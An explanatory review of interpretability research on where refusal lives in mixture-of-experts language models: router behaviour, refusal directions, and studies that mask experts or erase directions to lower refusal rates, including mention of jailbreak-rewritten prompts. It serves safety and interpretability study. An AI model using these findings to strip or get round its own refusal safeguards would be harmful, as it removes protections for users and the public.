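# Where refusal is located in mixture-of-experts language models

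## How a mixture-of-experts model works and what it means to locate refusal

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model uses only some of its weights to process each piece of text. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router, another small network that sends each piece of text to a few of the experts. Dense models, the older design, use all of their weights for every piece of text. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) write in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that most leading models, both open and closed, are MoE models.

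Developers train both dense and MoE chat models to turn down certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and researchers call this behaviour refusal. Because an MoE model is divided into distinct parts, one can ask which part produces refusal. It could be the router, a few experts, the attention mechanism that dense models also have, or a computation spread over all of them. The answer depends on what each part does and on what counts as locating refusal, which varies between papers.

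### Inside one layer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 2,880 entries in gpt-oss-20b, an open model described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to that vector, so the final vector is the sum of its starting value and every layer's contribution. This running sum is called the residual stream. The model uses the residual stream at the last token to compute a probability for each possible next token, adds one of those tokens to the text, and repeats the process. It therefore produces a refusal one token at a time, as it does any other text.

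Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The feed-forward network then transforms that vector with no access to the other tokens. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, write the two steps roughly like this, leaving out a rescaling of the vector before each block:

$$u_t = h_t + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1, \dots, h_t)$$

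$$h'_t = u_t + \mathrm{FFN}(u_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the stream at token $t$ as it enters the layer, $u_t$ is the stream after attention, and $h'_t$ is what the next layer receives.

Whether a model should refuse a request can depend on earlier text. The question "how do I kill it?" is harmless if the previous sentence was about a frozen computer program and alarming if it was about a neighbour's dog. A feed-forward network processing the last token can respond to this difference only after an attention block has carried information from the earlier sentence to that token.

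### From one feed-forward network to many

An MoE model keeps the attention block and replaces the feed-forward network with $N$ experts, each a feed-forward network in its own right. The layer's output becomes

$$h'_t = u_t + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i \, E_i(u_t)$$

where $E_i(u_t)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight. The router computes a score for each expert from $u_t$, usually with a single matrix multiplication. The $k$ experts with the highest scores run and the others do not (this is top-k routing). A function called softmax turns scores into positive weights. Every chosen expert processes the same vector, and the layer multiplies each output by its weight, sums the results and adds them to the stream. All of this happens afresh for every token in every layer, so one short prompt can pass through hundreds of different experts.

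Models differ in when they apply the softmax. Mixtral (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*) applies it only to the chosen experts, as does OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the weights sum to 1. OLMoE, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI and partners, computes weights over all the experts and then keeps the top few, so the remaining weights sum to less than 1 (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). An OLMoE expert's influence therefore also depends on the scores of the experts that were not chosen.

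During training, a router may come to use the same few experts for everything, which Dai and colleagues call routing collapse. Most developers penalise uneven use to prevent this, so the router is trained partly to balance use across experts, regardless of what the text means. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of the penalty that measures balance over a large batch of text, which is meant to let experts specialise more.

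Much of the research on refusal uses four open models. Most of the figures below come from their developers' reports, but the layer count for OLMoE comes from *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026), and the exact parameter counts for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). "Active" parameters are the weights that a single token uses.

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | k | Experts in the whole model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
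|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 256 | 47B | 13B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 6.9B | 1.3B |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 768 | 20.9B | 3.6B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6,144 | 30.5B | 3.3B |

The share of a model that one "expert" represents varies widely across the table. Disabling one expert removes an eighth of a layer's experts in Mixtral, but less than one per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Findings about "a single expert" in these two models are therefore not equivalent.

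The number of possible expert combinations also grows quickly. Dai and colleagues calculate that choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 from 64, as each OLMoE layer does, allows 4,426,165,368. Nobody can test them all, so researchers have to shortlist experts first, typically by counting how often the router picks each one, and any bias in the shortlist carries over into the result.

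The experts are only part of what runs on each token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that people confuse two fractions when they describe sparsity. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a token uses 6.25 per cent of the experts but about 11 per cent of the parameters, because attention and a few other parts run in full every time. In OpenAI's breakdown of gpt-oss-20b, attention holds 0.64 billion of the 20.9 billion parameters, about 3 per cent, but nearly 18 per cent of the parameters active on a token. Attention's small share of the total is therefore a poor reason to exclude it when looking for where refusal is located.

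### Shared experts and other variations

Some designs add a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing. Dai and colleagues argued that when many tokens need the same knowledge, several routed experts will each store a copy of it, and that a shared expert could store it once instead. In their formula, the shared expert's output is added to the residual stream without a router weight.

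None of the four models in the table has a shared expert. Muennighoff and colleagues tried shared experts and found them ineffective, and the Qwen Team dropped the ones in its previous MoE generation. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) finds no explicit shared expert in gpt-oss-20b either, but finds one in Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. More recent large models have tended to include them. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 512 experts per layer, brings back a single shared expert alongside the 10 that its router picks. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the combination of shared and routed experts in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active.

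This is a gap in the study of refusal. A shared expert runs on both harmful and harmless prompts, so counting the router's choices cannot show whether it contributes to refusal, and blocking only routed experts leaves it active. Results from the four models above may carry over to models with shared experts, but we cannot assume they do.

DeepSeek-V4 differs from the simple picture in two more ways. Its first few MoE layers pick experts with a fixed rule based on the token's identity, so the word "kill" goes to the same experts in those layers whatever the context. It also widens the residual stream into several parallel copies, which the model mixes between layers. Methods that treat the stream as one vector per token would need some adapting for this model.

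### Refusal as a direction

Researchers usually measure refusal inside a model, before it produces any text, by using a direction in the space of its activations. Activations are the vectors that the model computes as it runs. The component of a vector along a direction is a single number that measures how far the vector points that way.

The standard way to get such a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects harmful prompts and harmless prompts, records the residual stream at a fixed layer and token position for each prompt, averages each set, and subtracts:

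$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|} \sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|} \sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(p)$$

Here $x(p)$ is the recorded vector for prompt $p$. Features the two sets share, such as grammar, length or the chat format, tend to cancel, which leaves the systematic differences.

Strictly speaking, what remains is a harm direction. In a well-behaved chat model the harmful prompts are also the ones that the model refuses, so the subtraction alone cannot tell "this request is harmful" from "I am about to decline". The vector earns the name of refusal direction only if changing it changes refusals. (Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found separate directions for the two.)

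The method became famous through work on dense models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions by difference in means and selected one by its effect on refusals. Erasing that direction from the residual stream largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This was striking because refusal covers topics as different as weapons and fraud, and could have depended on dozens of separate mechanisms.

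### What the experts add: a small example

In an MoE layer, one can split the component along a refusal direction into contributions. Take a layer with four experts, of which the router picks two. The current token belongs to a harmful request, and after attention the residual stream already has a component of 3.0 along the refusal direction. The router picks the first expert with weight 0.6 and the second with weight 0.4. The first expert's output has a component of 2.0 along the direction and the second's has 0.5. Together they add

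$$0.6 \times 2.0 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 1.4$$

and the stream leaves the layer at 3.0 + 1.4 = 4.4. The third and fourth experts did not run, so it makes no difference what they would have produced.

The first expert supplied 1.2 of the 4.4, or 27 per cent. Another 68 per cent was already there before any expert in this layer ran. It came from this layer's attention block and all earlier layers, including their experts. Erasing the direction from the stream at this point removes the whole 4.4, wherever it came from. Marbut and colleagues make this point about steering, the method of adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs. A vector that they compute from a whole layer's output can control refusal in MoE models too, but it does not identify which component produced the signal.

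The arithmetic in the example is exact, because the component of a sum is the sum of the components. But the example is much too simple to model behaviour, because later layers transform the stream non-linearly. Their routers also take the stream as input, so a change at this layer can alter which experts run in those layers.

### More than one direction

Later work has qualified the single-direction result without overturning it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for directions, adjusting a vector step by step until it controlled refusal and had little effect on harmless prompts. They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in dense models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Combining a cone's basis vectors in any non-negative proportions gives another direction that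 controls refusal.

In their comparison with the older method, erasing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Erasing the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. So the difference-in-means direction probably captures something besides refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. Erasing one at an early layer can change how strongly the other appears at later layers, because the layers in between are non-linear. A right angle at one layer is therefore weak evidence that two mechanisms are separate. To support that claim, researchers have to intervene on one mechanism and measure whether the other changes.

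In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition of refusal that covers unsafe requests, requests a model cannot fulfil, requests too vague to answer, and harmless requests a model wrongly declines. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Unsafe requests clustered together, apart from the vague and impossible ones. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, and found a core set of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with more specialised ones. All three of their models were dense, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results don't establish how refusal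 works in an MoE model.

### Three meanings of "located"

A claim that refusal is located in some part of a model, such as an expert, a layer or a direction, can mean at least three things, each of which requires a different experiment to test.

Refusal may be readable from a part of the model. To test this, a researcher trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on that part's activations and checks whether it can predict that a prompt is harmful or that the model will refuse. This is the weakest of the three claims, because a part can carry information that plays no role in the outcome. The residual stream passes through every layer, so once a signal is in it, all later parts receive that signal.

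A part of the model may be necessary for refusal, meaning that refusal fails without it. The usual way to test this for an expert is masking, which prevents the router from selecting it. A part may also be sufficient, meaning that changing it alone makes the model refuse.

In the four-expert layer, refusal can be readable from an expert's output even if that expert is neither necessary nor sufficient for refusal. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that the model refuses whenever the stream's component along the direction is above 4.0 as it leaves the layer. A probe on the first expert's output would do well, so refusal is readable there. If we mask that expert, the router replaces it with the third, whose output has no component along the direction, and gives the second and third experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The layer now adds 0.35, the stream leaves at 3.35, and the model no longer refuses,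 so the first expert was necessary. If the threshold had been 3.0, the model would still have refused and the same expert would have looked dispensable, even though nothing about it had changed. The first expert is also not sufficient, because if we force it to add its full 1.2 on a harmless prompt whose stream stands at 0.5, the total is only 1.7, well below both thresholds.

Negative results from masking can be misleading for the same reason. If either of two experts can push the stream over the threshold, masking them one at a time will make both seem unnecessary, though the model needs at least one of them. Positive results can also mislead, because a model with masked experts may stop refusing only because it is damaged and produces gibberish. A careful study therefore masks randomly chosen experts as a control and checks what the model produced in place of a refusal. Marbut and colleagues,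 for instance, sort outputs into refusals, full responses and non-responses. They count only full responses towards the compliance rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers, which papers often call the attack success rate.

Sufficiency can mislead too, because adding a direction strongly enough can evidently produce refusal even if the model hardly depends on that direction in ordinary use. Joad and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on prompts chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough raised refusals to at least 92 per cent of both, so each direction was sufficient by that test. But none was close to necessary on its own. On a pool of harmful prompts that the model had refused, removing any one category's direction undid at most 14.1 per cent of the refusals, while removing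 a direction computed from all 11 categories together undid 81.1 per cent. The result was less clear in Qwen-7B-Chat, where removing one category's direction undid 73.5 per cent.

Different meanings of "locating" refusal are easy to confuse when groups of experts are labeled as if they were parts of one mechanism. *SAFEX* (2025), a study of several MoE models, names one group for detecting harmful content and another for controlling the response. Linear probes can identify harmful content from the "detection" experts' output, but this doesn't show whether the model needs those experts to detect it. Masking the "control" experts reduces refusals, which supports a claim that they are necessary for refusal.

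## Whether the router sends harmful requests to different experts

The simplest explanation of refusal in an MoE model is that the router sends tokens from harmful requests to a few experts that specialise in refusing, and sends tokens from harmless requests elsewhere. If this were right, researchers could locate refusal by tracking which experts the router selects. Work on "safety experts", such as *SAFEX*, often starts by looking for experts that matter more on harmful prompts.

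The hypothesis that the router controls refusal can be tested without altering the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, reason that if the hypothesis is true, replacing a harmless request with a harmful one, or a compliant answer with a refusal, should change which experts the router chooses about as much as a new topic does. In their experiments, these replacements changed the choice much less.

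### The topic confound

Marbut and colleagues counted how often the router picked each expert on 200 harmful prompts and on 200 harmless ones, then subtracted one count from the other. They counted only the highest-scoring expert for each of the last five tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, the router used most experts about equally on both sets and a few much more on one set than on the other.

Some of this contrast comes from counting only the top expert. In gpt-oss-20b, the top expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so all four experts that run contribute almost equally. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, the apparent concentration in a few experts largely disappeared.

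A more serious problem is the topic confound, which arises because harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in subject. Harmful sets contain many requests about hacking, weapons and fraud, while harmless sets contain more about recipes, essays and travel. An expert that the router selects more often for harmful prompts may therefore specialize in a subject such as hacking.

Suppose the router picks one expert for 30 per cent of the tokens in prompts about computer security and 5 per cent of the tokens in other prompts, whether or not the prompts are harmful. If 40 per cent of harmful prompts are about computer security, the router picks this expert for 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15 per cent of the tokens in harmful prompts. If only 2 per cent of harmless prompts are about computer security, the figure for harmless prompts is 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 5 = 5.5 per cent. The router picks the expert nearly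 three times as often in harmful prompts only because more of them are about computer security.

Masking the expert would not necessarily reveal that it specialises in hacking as a topic rather than in harmful requests. A model that processes text about hacking less well may also be worse at detecting harmful requests about it, so refusals could fall in either case. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic is safer.

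In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) measured how much this matters in five dense models. For each model, Schwarz computed a difference-in-means direction from 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, then scored new requests by their component along it. On a broad test set, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 99 per cent of the time. On 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar wording, that figure fell to between 70 and 86 per cent (chance is 50).

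Classifiers that used only the text also did worse on the pairs, so the requests in each pair are harder to tell apart. But when Schwarz trained the activation classifiers on matched pairs instead, they again distinguished harmful from harmless requests in all three models tested. The activations therefore contain information about harm beyond the topic, and the broad comparison mixes harm with topic.

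Vocabulary causes a similar problem, because a router that responds to alarming words could look as if it responds to harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this kind of error in linear probes for harmful requests, which flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Two measures of routing

Zhang and colleagues compare routing with two measures. The first, Jensen–Shannon divergence, uses the weights that the router gives to every expert in a layer. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the weights of expert $i$ on two tokens, and $m_i$ is the average of $p_i$ and $q_i$, the divergence is

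$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two tokens have identical weights and 1 when they have no experts in common. In a layer with four experts, changing the weights from 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.009. Changing them from 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 to 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0, which replaces the leading expert with another, gives 0.6. Zhang and colleagues compare tokens at the same position in two texts and average the divergence over positions and layers.

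The second measure is top-8 overlap. For each text and layer, it lists the eight experts with the highest total routing weight over all tokens. The overlap is the number of experts that two texts' lists share, averaged over layers, so it runs from 0 to 8. Two random lists would share 2 experts on average in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, and 0.5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128.

### Refusing and complying with the same request

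In their first probe, Zhang and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with two continuations, a refusal and a compliant answer. They fed both through the model instead of letting it generate its own text, a technique called teacher forcing, and recorded routing on the continuation tokens. As a control, they compared routing between refusals of different harmful prompts.

| Model | Overlap, refusal and compliance | Overlap, two refusals (control) | Divergence, refusal and compliance | Divergence, two refusals (control) |
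|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.0434 | 0.2466 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.0135 | 0.3491 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.0054 | 0.0309 |

In gpt-oss-20b, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request used nearly the same experts, while refusals of two different requests had only 5.34 of 8 experts in common. The request therefore affected routing more than the kind of response did. DeepSeek-V2-Lite shows the same pattern, but it also has two shared experts per layer that neither measure covers.

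The evidence from Qwen3-30B-A3B is less consistent. Its divergences are far apart, but its overlaps, 7.18 and 6.71, are close. This may be because the overlap pools all tokens before ranking the experts, while the divergence compares one position at a time.

This probe tests whether writing a refusal takes different experts from writing a compliant answer, and mostly it doesn't. The probe can't show whether the model uses special experts to recognise harm while reading the prompt. In these models a token can't affect the processing of earlier tokens, so the model processes the prompt identically before both continuations, and any such experts run in both cases.

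Even if the top experts are mostly the same, a few could still be specific to refusal. An overlap of 7.18 means that 0.82 of the top eight experts differ in an average layer, or about 39 places across the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In gpt-oss-20b, only about two places differ across 24 layers. But an expert that matters on a single decisive token, such as the first word of a refusal, may not appear in the top eight when the weights are added up over a long continuation.

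### A refusal prefix on harmless tasks

The second probe uses only harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues compared routing on coding and translation tasks with and without a fixed prefix designed to produce a refusal.

With the topic unchanged, the overlap was 7.04 for coding and 7.68 for translation, and the divergences were 0.0098 and 0.0346 respectively. Between coding and translation with the same prefix, the overlap fell to 2.93 and the divergence rose to 0.3379. So pushing the model towards refusal left most of the leading experts in place, while changing the topic replaced most of them.

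The change of topic was extreme, so almost any other change would look small next to it. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, specifies that the coding tasks were Python problems from HumanEval and the translation tasks came from a collection of Cherokee and English text. Joad and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of refusal in dense models, so refusing a coding task because of a prefix may also differ from refusing a dangerous request.

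*RARE* also indicates how large the topic confound can be. Coding and translation prompts, both harmless, had a divergence of 0.4149, while harmful prompts had a divergence of 0.5217 from coding prompts and 0.7072 from translation prompts. (The last figure is above 0.693, the maximum with natural logarithms, which suggests that the team used base 2.) Two harmless subjects can differ almost as much as a harmful and a harmless one, so the comparisons with harmful prompts don't by themselves show that the router singles out harm.

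### Matched harmful and harmless prompts

The third probe is the most direct test of whether intent affects routing. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts by hand to remove the harm while keeping the topic and sentence structure. For example, a request for plans to turn a city into ruins became a request for plans to build a beautiful city, and a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity became one for instructions on getting a legal identity.

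The average divergence between matched prompts was 0.1006. For random pairs it was 0.2362 among the harmful prompts and 0.2282 among the harmless ones. Removing the harmful intent therefore changed routing less than half as much as switching to another prompt of the same kind.

Still, the divergence of 0.10 is about 43 per cent of that between random pairs, and about ten times the effect of the refusal prefix on coding tasks. So intent does seem to affect routing somewhat.

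It is hard to say how much of the 0.10 comes from intent. "Destroy" and "create" would probably produce somewhat different routing even in two harmless requests. Some rewrites also change more than intent. For example, one turns a question about breaking up a marriage into one about courtship. When a rewrite changes the prompt's length, the measure compares tokens that no longer correspond. A useful control would change the same number of words but keep the request harmful.

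The sample is also small. Zhang and colleagues list seven pairs and give the averages without a measure of spread, so one unusual pair could shift the averages a great deal.

A larger dataset would help, but harmful and harmless requests are difficult to match at any scale. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a dataset built from 183,660 harmful requests, with harmless versions that keep as many of the original words as possible. The median pair still differs by seven words. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. For "own", pairs with the word only in the harmless request were more common, by 14,815. A router could send the two requests in a pair to different experts because of such words, without any information about intent.

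### Why intent can move routing a little

The router's arithmetic helps to explain these results. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a router is usually a single matrix, so similar input vectors must produce similar scores. They confirmed this in five models. Two prompts on the same subject tend to have similar vectors, so the router tends to send them to similar experts.

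Suppose that a harmless prompt gives the vector $h$ at some token and its harmful twin gives $h + \delta$. If $r_i$ is the router's row of weights for expert $i$, that expert's score changes by

$$r_i \cdot (h + \delta) - r_i \cdot h = r_i \cdot \delta$$

Harmful intent changes the score unless $\delta$ is at right angles to $r_i$, so the score usually changes at least slightly. The choice of experts changes only if an unchosen expert overtakes a chosen one. Suppose the router chooses two experts from scores of 2.0, 1.6, 1.5 and 0.3. Raising the third score by 0.05 leaves the choice unchanged, but raising it by 0.2 replaces the second expert with the third. The harm signal can therefore change the experts only at tokens where two scores are close.

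Wang and colleagues found that tokens with quite different vectors can also get similar scores, so similar routing for a harmful prompt and its twin is no evidence that the model represents them alike. Experts that both prompts use may receive different vectors from each and produce different outputs, so refusal could depend on what happens inside those experts.

Routing on the prompt also does not reliably predict routing during the answer. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini pairs of related questions and found that it used nearly identical experts while reading both questions in a pair. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and they could not predict which from the prompts. In its deeper layers, gpt-oss-20b used the same experts even for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon until generation began.

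This weakens the second and third probes, which cover only the prompt. In a model like gpt-oss-20b, deep layers that treat all prompts alike would lower the average divergence regardless of intent. Zhang and colleagues did not compare routing while a model writes a refusal with routing while it answers the harmless twin, and that comparison could show a larger difference.

"Topic" also only loosely describes what routers respond to. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick each expert, then grouped those features by meaning. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE, compared with one group if each expert had a single subject and about 16.6 if the features were random. An expert that looks like a specialist in computer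 security probably also responds to several unrelated things.

The three probes are evidence against a wholesale switch, in which harmful requests follow a separate path through the model. *RARE* suitably limits its conclusion, noting that the probes "do not exclude behavior-associated experts".

### Routing in Mixtral

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) studies a different model, Mixtral 8x7B, and also intervenes on the experts. It compares 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts. Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts each, or 256 layer-expert pairs.

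Siddiky scored each pair in two ways. The activation score is the expert's share of the router's selections in its layer. The gradient score measures how sensitive the model's prediction error is to small changes in the router's weights for that expert. An expert can score high on one and low on the other, because the router may select an expert often even if small changes to those weights would barely affect the error.

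The two groups of prompts looked much alike by the activation score. Reaching 80 per cent of selections took 176 pairs on harmless prompts and 174 on harmful ones, and would take 205 if all pairs were used equally. Siddiky labelled a pair as preferring one group if its average scores differed by at least 5 percentage points and the higher score was at least 8 per cent. Under this rule, 216 of the 256 pairs were shared, 22 preferred harmless prompts and 18 preferred harmful ones. The gradient score, with its own cut-offs, gave 245 shared pairs, 6 preferring harmless prompts and 5 preferring harmful ones.

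These counts depend on cut-offs that Siddiky chose after looking at the scores. With only 10 prompts in each group, some pairs would probably pass the cut-offs by chance. Splitting a set of harmless prompts at random and counting the pairs that pass when the halves are compared would show how many. Siddiky also didn't match the prompts by topic, so some of the 18 pairs linked to harmful prompts may reflect the prompts' topics rather than their harmfulness.

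The two scores indicated different depths. Expert selection was most concentrated in layers 8 to 15, where the busiest expert received about 30 per cent of its layer's selections at the peak, compared with 12.5 per cent if all experts were used equally. In the last eight layers, harmful prompts were spread over slightly more experts than harmless ones, whereas one would expect them to be spread over fewer if a few refusal experts handled them there.

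Gradient scores were highest at the end of the model. The top expert's score was roughly 90 times higher in the last layer than in the first on harmless prompts, and 120 times higher on harmful ones. But eight of the ten highest-scoring pairs were the same for harmless and harmful prompts, so we can infer little about refusal in particular from this concentration.

Mixtral may also be a poor model for finding specialised experts. Its developers found that routing followed syntax more than subject, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its experts show little specialisation because they began as copies of a dense model's feed-forward networks. Even if Mixtral's routing differs only weakly between harmful and harmless prompts, the difference may be larger in OLMoE or Qwen3.

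### Suppressing five pairs

Siddiky then suppressed five layer-expert pairs at a time and tested the model on 100 harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 when the pairs were chosen by activation score, and from 34 to 22 when they were chosen by gradient score. These counts include any response that did not meaningfully comply, so they do not separate clear refusals from evasive or confused answers.

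The two baselines differ by 10 refusals, as much as the entire effect in the first experiment, even though both come from the same unaltered model. Siddiky notes that they come from separate runs. Something other than suppressing experts, such as random sampling or the labelling of responses, could therefore shift the count by a similar amount.

A fairer test uses the paired results, since each experiment ran every prompt both with and without suppression. In the first experiment, 18 prompts went from refusal to compliance and 8 went the other way. In the second, the numbers were 15 and 3. If suppression had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. An exact McNemar's test of that assumption, using the published counts, gives two-sided p-values of about 0.08 for the first experiment and 0.008 for the second.

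The first result could easily be chance, but the second probably isn't, even allowing for the two tests. Still, the p-value doesn't show that those five pairs matter more to refusal than others, because Siddiky did not suppress randomly chosen pairs for comparison. Since one expert is such a large part of a Mixtral layer, perhaps suppressing any five pairs would have weakened refusal as much.

The result also fits the hypothesis poorly because, in both experiments, Siddiky suppressed pairs that *harmless* prompts preferred. If a separate group of refusal experts handled harmful requests, suppressing the pairs that harmful prompts preferred should reduce refusals the most, but the study did not test those pairs. If the drop in refusals is real, it suggests that refusal in Mixtral depends partly on experts that the model uses more for harmless requests than for harmful ones.

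## What happens to refusal when a few experts are disabled

Even if harmful and harmless requests pass through mostly the same experts, refusal could still depend on a few of them. Disabling experts tests this more directly than counting the router's choices. Siddiky tried this in Mixtral, but didn't disable random experts for comparison. *SAFEX* covers more models and reports a larger effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 93.6 to 71.6 per cent. Interpreting this result requires knowing how the team chose the 12 and what the router does when it can no longer pick them.

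### How *SAFEX* chooses its experts

*SAFEX* builds three groups of prompts. The regular group contains harmful requests from existing benchmarks, in categories such as fraud and illegal activities. The jailbreak group contains the same requests, rewritten to get past a model's refusals. The benign group contains harmless requests.

For each group, the team estimated how often the router picks each expert. A single estimate depends partly on which prompts happen to be in the sample, so the team drew several samples from each group, listed the most frequently picked experts in each sample, and kept only the experts that appeared on every list:

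$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(X) = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}^{(k)}(X)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}^{(k)}(X)$ is the list from sample $k$ of group $X$. If the samples are independent, an expert with an 80 per cent chance of appearing on each list has only a 33 per cent chance of appearing on all five. The procedure therefore removes many experts that rank highly by luck, but it can't remove a bias that every sample shares, such as the topic confound.

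The team then defined two sets of experts:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{id}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{regular}) \cap \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{jailbreak})$$

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{ctrl}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{regular}) \setminus \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{jailbreak})$$

*SAFEX* interprets the first set as experts that detect harmful content, since the regular and jailbreak prompts both ask for something harmful. It interprets the second set as experts that control the response, since the model refuses the regular prompts more often.

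Neither definition uses the benign group, so an expert that the router picks often for any text would count as a detection expert. An expert that it picks often for everything except jailbreak prompts, which tend to be oddly worded, would count as a control expert. This is a realistic worry because *SAFEX* reports that routing on benign prompts resembles routing on regular ones. Removing the benign group's top experts from both sets would have been a simple safeguard.

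It is also unclear which experts the team counted. The formula in the preprint assumes each token uses one expert per layer, but Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight. If the team counted only the highest-scoring expert, the lists could exaggerate how concentrated the routing is, as Marbut and colleagues found with their own count in gpt-oss-20b.

### Testing the detection experts

*SAFEX* tested the first set by training a linear probe on each expert's output, averaged over the tokens of a prompt, to predict whether the prompt was harmful. For comparison, it also trained probes on five random experts from nearby positions. The probes on the detection experts had higher accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) in all the models shown.

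The random baseline makes this more informative than a probe score alone, since a probe can probably detect harm to some degree from almost any expert. But the detection experts are by definition among those the router picks most often, and most randomly chosen experts are not. A probe may do better on the detection experts because they run on more tokens of a prompt, which makes the average less noisy. Random experts that the router picks equally often would have been a fairer baseline.

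### Masking the control experts

The team tested the second set by masking it and measuring refusals of harmful requests again. The last column of the table gives the refusal rate after masking as a share of the rate before.

| Model | Experts masked | Routed experts in the model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 76% |
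| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 74% |
| deepseek-moe-16b-chat | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 76% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 72% |

Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests the team used about 500 prompts. A 20-point fall on that many prompts is much too large to be sampling noise.

Masking 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.2 per cent of the total, lowered refusal by 22 points. If every expert mattered equally, the drop should have been about 0.2 points. The router selects the masked experts more often than average, but this explains only part of the gap. Each token passes through 8 × 48 = 384 experts, so even if the router had picked all 12 for every token, they would have made up only 3 per cent of the experts that ran.

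However, about three quarters of the refusals remain in all four models. *SAFEX* concludes that safety depends disproportionately on a few experts, which fairly describes the quarter that disappears. The rest must come from other parts of the model, such as the remaining routed experts, attention, or the shared experts that two of the four models have and that masking leaves active.

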